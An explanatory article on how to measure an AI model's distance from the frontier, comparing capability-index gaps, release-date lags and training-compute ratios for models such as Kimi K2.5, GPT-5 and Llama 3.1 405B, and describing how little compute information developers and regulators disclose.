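# Measuring how far an AI model is behind the frontier of its time

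## What it means to be behind the frontier of one's time

In artificial intelligence, the frontier is the group of the most capable models at a given date. Leading companies move it every few weeks or months by releasing something better, so people ask how far any other developer's new model is behind the best models of its time. They answer in different units. They may say that the model was trained with a hundredth of the computation used in the largest known training run, that it scores eight points lower on a test, or that it does what a leading private model did half a year earlier. All three can be true of one model, and each depends on choices that people usually leave unstated.

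### Basic terms

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely next time. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records on AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 670 years to do that many.

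A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as exam questions with an answer key or software bugs with tests that a repair must pass. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scores 150.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* counts some open models among the most powerful systems in the world, but the best are closed.

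### Which frontier

On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an ECI of 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. How far it was behind the frontier that day depends on what "the frontier" means.

| Meaning of "frontier" | What Kimi K2.6 faces | Distance in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Best released model | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 behind |
| Top few: the best model of each of three leading developers, averaged | GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, mean 156.8 | 5.2 behind |
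| Best other open-weight model | GLM-5.1, 149.9 | 1.7 ahead |
| Best model of any kind, released or not | Unknown | At least 6.1 behind |

Most comparisons use the best released model because outsiders can test it, and "the frontier" without further qualification normally means that model. But the result then depends on which model is chosen as best. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, and Transformer's *Going in blind* describes both as having credible claims to be the best in the world. Epoch AI scores them at 155.3 and 155.9, with uncertainty ranges more than ten points wide. Choosing between two models this close is nearly arbitrary, and averaging the top few models avoids the choice.

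Comparing a model only with others of its kind serves a different purpose. A hospital that had to keep patient records on its own computers could not use GPT-5.4 Pro, so for that hospital Kimi K2.6 was the frontier. Some developers of small models compare them with the best model of about the same size. This works mainly for open-weight models, because closed developers seldom publish parameter counts. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a model that is "state of the art for an open model" can be well behind the best closed models.

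Nobody outside the leading companies can measure how far a model is behind the best model in existence, released or not. That model is at least as good as the best released one, so a comparison among released models may understate the distance but cannot overstate it. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own estimates, noting that leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

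Several 2026 accounts document the practice of keeping the strongest models from general release. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model to date, with a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic kept it from general release and, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), still offered its successor, Mythos 5, by invitation only in August. By then the company had a stronger internal model, which its staff used heavily for coding and data generation and which it had no plans to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

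It is harder to say how much stronger such models are. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios noted that Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous and give no scores, but there is some other evidence for their claim. By then, an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, made with the help of an unreleased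 version of Claude. The hidden part of the gap seems to have been modest in August and large in November, so no single correction factor would have fitted both months.

Holding models back can also make followers appear to catch up. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a follower releases one with the same scores in August. The follower is two months behind if we count from the leader's release, but seven months behind if we count from when the leader finished the model. If a leader starts waiting longer to release its models, the lag measured from release dates will therefore shrink even if followers have not sped up.

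### Which date

A model can be dated by when its developer finishes training it, announces it or releases it, or by when somebody later tests it. The end of training is probably the fairest date for when a company had a capability, but companies rarely publish it. Announcement and release dates are public, but they can be months apart.

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, is the standard example of a gap between announcement and release. OpenAI announced its results on 20 December 2024, and Willison (2024) reported them that day in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. OpenAI released the model to customers 117 days later, on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Epoch AI lists the first date as the publication date and the second as the release date of the version it scores.

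A model's measured lag behind o3 depends on whether it is counted from o3's release or its announcement. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, caught up with o3, with an ECI of 148.2 against o3's 147.3. It came 286 days (9.4 months) after o3's release and 403 days (13.2 months) after o3's announcement.

Another problem with the longer figure is that the December and April versions of o3 were different models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of visual puzzles, within a set budget, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The released model did far worse, with The Decoder reporting 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, and OpenAI confirmed the difference between the two models, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. The ECI of 147.3 belongs to the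 April version, so pairing it with the December date means counting from a day when that model had not yet been shown to the public.

An announcement does not guarantee a release. On 4 April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a post preserved by Willison (2025) that there was a "change of plans" and o3 would come out "after all". Had the earlier plan stood, a frontier dated by announcements would have included a model that no customer ever used. Release dates are the safer default for comparing products. Announcement dates are suitable for identifying when a company first showed that something was possible, but only when used with the scores from the announcement.

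### Which version

Even with the frontier and the date fixed, a model's name is not enough to establish what somebody tested. Anthropic's public Claude Fable 5 shares its parameters with the invitation-only Mythos 5 but has extra filters. On cybersecurity tasks, these filters redirect the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an outsider who tests Fable 5 there is mostly measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

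*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It splits a paper's distance from the frontier into three parts. Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the frontier model available at the time of testing. Tier lag arises when the testers chose a weaker model even though a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The third part is unreported configuration, such as whether the model could reason at length or use tools, and how the testers worded their prompts.

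Gringras and Salahshoor measure distance mainly in ECI points because of tier lag. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the cheaper Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so their release dates don't distinguish them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano also share a release date, 7 August 2025, but their scores are 150.0, 145.6 and 141.0. GPT-5 nano was therefore nine points behind GPT-5 on the day both were released.

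For the audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of scholarly publications, used a language model to screen 112,303 candidates, and kept 18,574 papers that evaluate named models. They could compute a gap for 12,668 of these by subtracting the ECI of the best model in the paper from the ECI of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, a little less than one generation of models. They estimated a generation at about 12 points by averaging the differences within four pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year.

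The direction of this result is hard to dispute, since 10,341 papers came out behind the frontier model assigned to them and only 153 came out ahead. The size of the gap is less certain, because fewer than one in five of the papers with readable full text state when the testing took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the tested model's release date if that was later. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a full year. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52.

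That last figure is so close to the one for a year's delay that 180 days may be too short for many papers. However, the papers with dates are not a random sample, since 28% of medical papers state a date and only 5% of coding papers do. Researchers usually seem to test models below the frontier, but 10.45 points may overstate the gap.

The tier figures are even more fragile. The median tier gap was 12.63 points where a stronger sibling existed, but most of those cases pair GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 with GPT-4 of March 2023, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the 90-day window. Gringras and Salahshoor report that this change alone lowers the median to 8.54 points.

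When a paper doesn't report how a model was configured, readers can't calculate how many points the settings added to or took from its score. Of the papers that tested models with a reasoning mode and had readable full text, 21% said whether the mode was on. Any claim that a new model trails the frontier by a given number of points is uncertain for the same reason if the two scores come from different testers.

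### Ratios, gaps and months

Once the frontier, the date and the version are settled, "how far behind" can still mean three things. The compute ratio compares inputs by dividing the model's training compute by that of the largest known run at its release. The score gap compares results and is the difference between the model's score and the frontier's. The lag in months is the time between the release of the first frontier model to reach a score and the release of the later model that reaches it.

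These distances can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, as Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 show. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months later, was trained with 5.8 × 10^24, about one eighty-sixth as much. Yet their ECI scores are 147.4 and 148.2, a difference well inside the margin of error. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used more than eight times the compute. Converting a compute ratio into a score gap requires both developers to have got equal capability out of each operation, and these two plainly did not.

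Converting a gap in points to a gap in months requires an assumption about how fast the frontier was moving. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about 7 points and three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), put the gap at 8 points and four months for January to May 2026. GPT-5.5 is also 8 points ahead of GPT-5, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that gain. The gap in months also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the four-month gap would be six months.

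Converting a model's training compute into months behind the frontier requires a growth rate for the largest training runs. Even a correct rate gives only the date when someone first used that much compute, and the model they trained with it may have been much weaker.

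## Training compute as a share of the largest known run

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP when the largest known run used 10^26 has a compute ratio of 0.1. Both numbers take some work to establish.

### Counting the operations

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, anyone can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model's layers. At each layer, it calculates how the prediction error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each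 calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the two together add 4 operations. The rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which matters little unless the texts are very long.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying its 405 billion parameters by the number of tokens and then by 6 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI lists.

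Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The formula counts only the parameters active for each token, because the rest aren't used to process it. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any token. Moonshot trained it on roughly 30.5 trillion tokens, including those used for the earlier model it builds on. The formula gives 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5.8 × 10^24. Using the full trillion parameters would give 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place Kimi K2.5 among the largest training runs in the world.

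The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At full utilisation, that would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta put utilisation at 38% to 43%, which gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The two methods agree to within about a quarter, and the difference may come from hours when the chips were restarting or idle.

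Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate when a developer doesn't publish it. For a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Compute estimates for the same chips running for the same weeks can therefore differ by more than a factor of two. They assume lower values for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a good score, because the model spends much of that stage generating text.

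The hardware method can be applied even to secret runs if enough inputs are assumed. A contributor to the forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* supposed that a leading company could use 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation, and got 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is a guess about what such companies could afford in 2026, not an estimate of an observed run. It also assumes arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chips perform about twice as fast as on 16-bit ones. An 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP although it is less precise, so FLOP totals for runs at different precisions are not quite comparable. Where a developer discloses neither the tokens nor the hardware, researchers must infer the compute from test scores, prices or remarks by staff, with larger errors.

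### Dating the largest run

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest known training run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so its compute ratio was 0.76. xAI released Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025 and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in July 2025. Relative to Grok 4, Llama 3.1 405B's ratio is 0.08.

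Both divisions are correct, but only 0.76 measures Meta's run against the largest of its time. The 0.08 mostly reflects a year of growth at another company. A ratio is therefore close to useless without a date and the name of the larger run. Choosing the wrong year's record can easily make an old model look weak or a new one look impressive.

Even the current record is uncertain. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. If that figure is right, any model released since then has half the share it would have if compared with Grok 4.

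### Turning a ratio into years

Suppose the largest runs grow by a factor g every year. A model with compute ratio r then used as much compute as the largest runs did t years earlier, where g^t = 1/r. Solving for t gives

t = log(1/r) / log(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval runs from 4 to 6.

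| Comparison | Ratio | Years at 4× | Years at 5× | Years at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B with Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with Grok 4 | 0.076 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 | 0.0116 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Assuming growth of 4× a year instead of 5× makes every estimated lag 16% longer, and assuming 6× makes it 10% shorter. Those differences are tolerable, but using a growth rate from a different group of models is a larger risk. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, found growth of 4.2× a year since 2018 among the ten largest runs at any time, excluding the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowered the rate to 3.3×. For all notable language models since 2017, it found 9.5×. That rate is wrong for this purpose because language models started small and were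 catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. Kimi K2.5 would be 2.0 years behind at that rate, compared with 3.7 years at 3.3×.

The compute record also rises in jumps, which a smooth growth rate hides. The table puts Llama 3.1 405B two months behind the largest run, but Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used more compute seven months earlier. No known run exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra for over a year, and then Grok 3 used nine times as much compute. Where dated estimates exist, it is better to look up the first run that used at least as much compute as the model. For Kimi K2.5 that was GPT-4, released 2.9 years earlier, which is close to the formula's estimate.

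### Compute against test scores

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, with just over a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. If compute determined capability, Kimi K2.5 should have been about as good as the best models of early 2023. Epoch AI's data include many other models that outscore older ones trained with more compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
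|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

The compute ratio is hardest to defend as a measure of distance from the frontier when Kimi K2.5 is compared with GPT-5, because the two models came out less than six months apart. Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh of the compute and scored 1.8 points lower. The uncertainty ranges largely overlap, at 145.1 to 154.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5. Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, but even if the estimate were three times too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have used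 only about a quarter as much compute.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 roughly matched the previous summer's best model with about a tenth of the compute, but it was still behind the frontier. By the time it was released, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 154.2.

The table also does not show that compute is unimportant. OpenAI released GPT-5 and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b within two days of each other. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much training compute and scored 9 points higher. This comparison is far from a controlled experiment, but the two models have much more in common than models from different companies and years.

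A model can advance the frontier in capability while being more than a year behind it in compute. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier forward, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The ratio of such a model's compute to Grok 4's is below 0.2, which puts it more than a year behind at fivefold annual growth.

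The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the figure can't be explained by leaving that out. But Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. If they did, the best models may still need very large runs.

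### Effective compute

Developers keep finding training methods that get the same capability from fewer operations. Researchers account for this with effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some earlier date. If methods have become ten times as efficient since then, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP.

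Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress makes training about 3 times as efficient each year, with a range of 2 to 6. Over the 173 days between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, training would become 1.7 times as efficient at the threefold rate and 2.3 times as efficient at the sixfold rate. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, so progress at these rates leaves a factor of 5 to 7 unexplained.

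Over longer periods the correction becomes large and very uncertain. In the 2.9 years after GPT-4, a threefold yearly gain compounds to a factor of about 23, which would give Kimi K2.5 an effective compute of 1.4 × 10^26 by the standards of GPT-4's time, more than six times GPT-4's. A twofold gain would give 4 × 10^25, and a sixfold gain 10^27. Effective compute is a sensible explanation for Kimi K2.5's higher score, but this range is too wide to rank models by it.

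There may be no single right factor. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements do little or even harm in small runs and help more as runs grow, so a gain measured at one scale can't be assumed to hold at another. The gain from a mixture-of-experts design also depends on what share of the model's parameters is active. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the design is worth a factor of 3 when one parameter in 8 is active and 6 when one in 30 is. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, while Kimi K2.5 uses about one in 31. On that estimate, the design alone would nearly cancel Llama's sixfold advantage in compute.

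Two models with the same training compute can perform differently, depending on the balance between model size and training text. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens can give the same total for a large model trained on few tokens and a small one trained on many. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while the company's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, but Chinchilla was clearly better.

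Developers now often train a small model for longer, even though a larger model trained for less time would score better with the same training compute, because the small model will be cheaper to run for millions of customers. Such a model has a higher compute ratio than its capability would suggest. The money saved on running it can pay for longer reasoning before each answer, which improves results without increasing training compute.

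The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the text. Training on a token of spam takes as many operations as training on a token from a good textbook, so a developer that filters its data well can get a more capable model from the same compute. If the developer uses another model to write better training text, that computation usually isn't counted either.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

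How a developer divides its compute between the stages of training can matter more than the total. The clearest evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but very different test scores, the difference must have come from what the developer did after pretraining.

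Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of the company's models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's models, whose losses are on a different scale, show a larger jump.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
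| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much bigger pretrained model. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o and 12 points lower than o3, even though o3 was worse at predicting text. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

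The number of ECI points gained per fivefold increase in training compute has changed over time. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Reinforcement learning also makes total training compute harder to estimate. Outsiders who apply the 6 × parameters × tokens formula generally know only the number of pretraining tokens. As companies put more compute into reinforcement learning, these estimates will fall further short of the true total.

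According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute now reflects capability much less well than pretraining loss does, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Anthropic has an interest in how regulators measure AI, but its own models support at least the weaker of these claims.

### How developers with less compute keep up

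Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models.

Companies with less compute aren't obviously better placed to invent more efficient methods. A shortage of compute may push their researchers to find savings, as at the Chinese company DeepSeek, but testing ideas also takes compute, and richer companies can pay more for talent. Followers do copy leaders, and several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models' parameters, and a follower that learns of a new method on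 the day of release still needs months to train a model with it.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives developers with less compute their largest gain. The student's compute ratio excludes all the compute its teacher's developer used. Distillation needs little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling from Claude.

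Epoch AI's evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the apparent saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because the saving varies so much between tests, it is weak evidence of a saving in general ability. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept most of R1's score on MATH (83.9% against 97.3%) but scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5% and random guessing gives 25%. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers used other improvements besides distillation, so a factor of six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

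Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller without closing it, and that compute remains the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with a tenth of the compute, but half a year later. This is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion, because severalfold savings from distillation and half a year of better methods would together be roughly enough to explain the result. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Kimi K2.5 relied on either. Keeping level with the newest models is harder, because a follower cannot distil from a rival's unreleased model.

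### The final run and the research behind it

The compute ratio covers only the run that produced the finished model. Before that run, a company also uses compute to run experiments, generate training data and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of spending on research and development compute goes to final runs, using their earlier estimate for OpenAI and figures that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

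| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. When multiplied out, they show that OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research compute as a whole. The figures cover different periods and are in dollars, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in operations could be smaller.

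Three companies are too few to show whether followers spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do. One might expect them to, since the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai hardly does. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one family of video models, Hailuo. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu call that a lower bound because they could not remove Hailuo's research costs from the total.

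### Where the ratio is the better measure

Despite these problems, the compute ratio is harder to inflate than a test score. A developer can raise a score by training on the test questions, but can only raise the ratio honestly by doing more arithmetic, which costs money. (Lowering the ratio is easier, for instance by moving work into distillation or into generating data.) Compute also stays comparable over time. Good models eventually get nearly everything right on any given test, but operations from 2020 and 2026 can still be compared in the same ratio, apart from differences in precision.

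A company can also work out a run's training compute before starting it, when there is no model to test. This is useful to lawmakers, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws largely assume that more pretraining is the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other routes. McCandlish's disclosure provides an example, since several frontier Claude models would fall below the threshold. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. A lower threshold would cover those models, but lawmakers would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

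A government that wants a national model, perhaps trained on a public supercomputer as BLOOM and Apertus were, has to decide how large a machine to pay for and for how long. The compute used in the leading companies' training runs is the right comparison for that decision, because it is only about resources. But if the government's researchers work the way OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai do, the final run will account for only a tenth to a quarter of the computing bill.

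## Frontier compute that is not disclosed

A compute ratio requires a figure for the largest training run, but the companies that probably train the largest models don't publish one. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It rated nine of its estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Compute is often easier to determine for follower models, because many developers of open-weight models publish their parameter and token counts. In those cases, the ratio divides a calculated figure for the follower by an estimate for the frontier model that can be several times too high or too low.

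### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that make general-purpose AI models on whether they disclose each of 100 pieces of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

Much of that fall may come from changes to the index. Its makers introduced 55 new indicators in 2025, tightened others and kept only 9 unchanged. They also scored a different group of companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

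For compute ratios, the fall matters less than how little companies disclose about compute. The average company satisfied 26% of the nine indicators on compute. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training runs, and both satisfied all nine indicators. Google and xAI satisfied one each, and OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none. Neither IBM nor Writer is a candidate for the largest run. IBM put the final pretraining run of its Granite 3 8B model at $2 million, and Writer put the cost of its whole model at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute.

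Outsiders often don't even know what type of chip a model was trained on. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) searched the documentation of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, and found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of them. Epoch AI's database lists the training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models. Public reports link OpenAI and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither company says which chips trained which model.

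### What regulators can find out

European officials can get training compute figures that the public can't. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, commit to recording each model's training compute. They enter it in the code's *Model Documentation Form*, to at least two significant figures for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, and businesses that build products on the model get no compute figure. The AI Office can also ask for the parameter count, the number of tokens and the chip-days, so it could check a company's figure using both the model's size and the hardware.

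Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, officials see these records only if the AI Office requests them and states a legal basis. Officials must then keep them confidential. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information. Officials might therefore be able to compare different developers' training runs, while everyone else has to guess how they compare.

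US state laws provide even less information. A developer that acknowledges being covered by California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act reveals only that it has passed the laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model that covers details such as release date, languages and intended uses, but not training compute.

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let a government agency limit the growth of "inputs to the development of frontier models". The agency could hardly enforce a limit on compute without knowing how much each company used, but its having those figures would not in itself make them public. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

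### Estimates from hardware and cost

The most direct estimates multiply the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. For GPT-4, Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, so 95 days at full speed would give 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 therefore implies a utilisation of about a third. If a leak is accurate, the remaining uncertainty is less than a factor of two, since 25% utilisation would give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 45% would give 2.9 × 10^25.

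Epoch AI could also use this method for Grok 2 and Grok 3, because xAI and its founder Elon Musk had talked publicly about their hardware and training times. It rates both estimates as high-precision, even though xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the transparency index, tied for last place.

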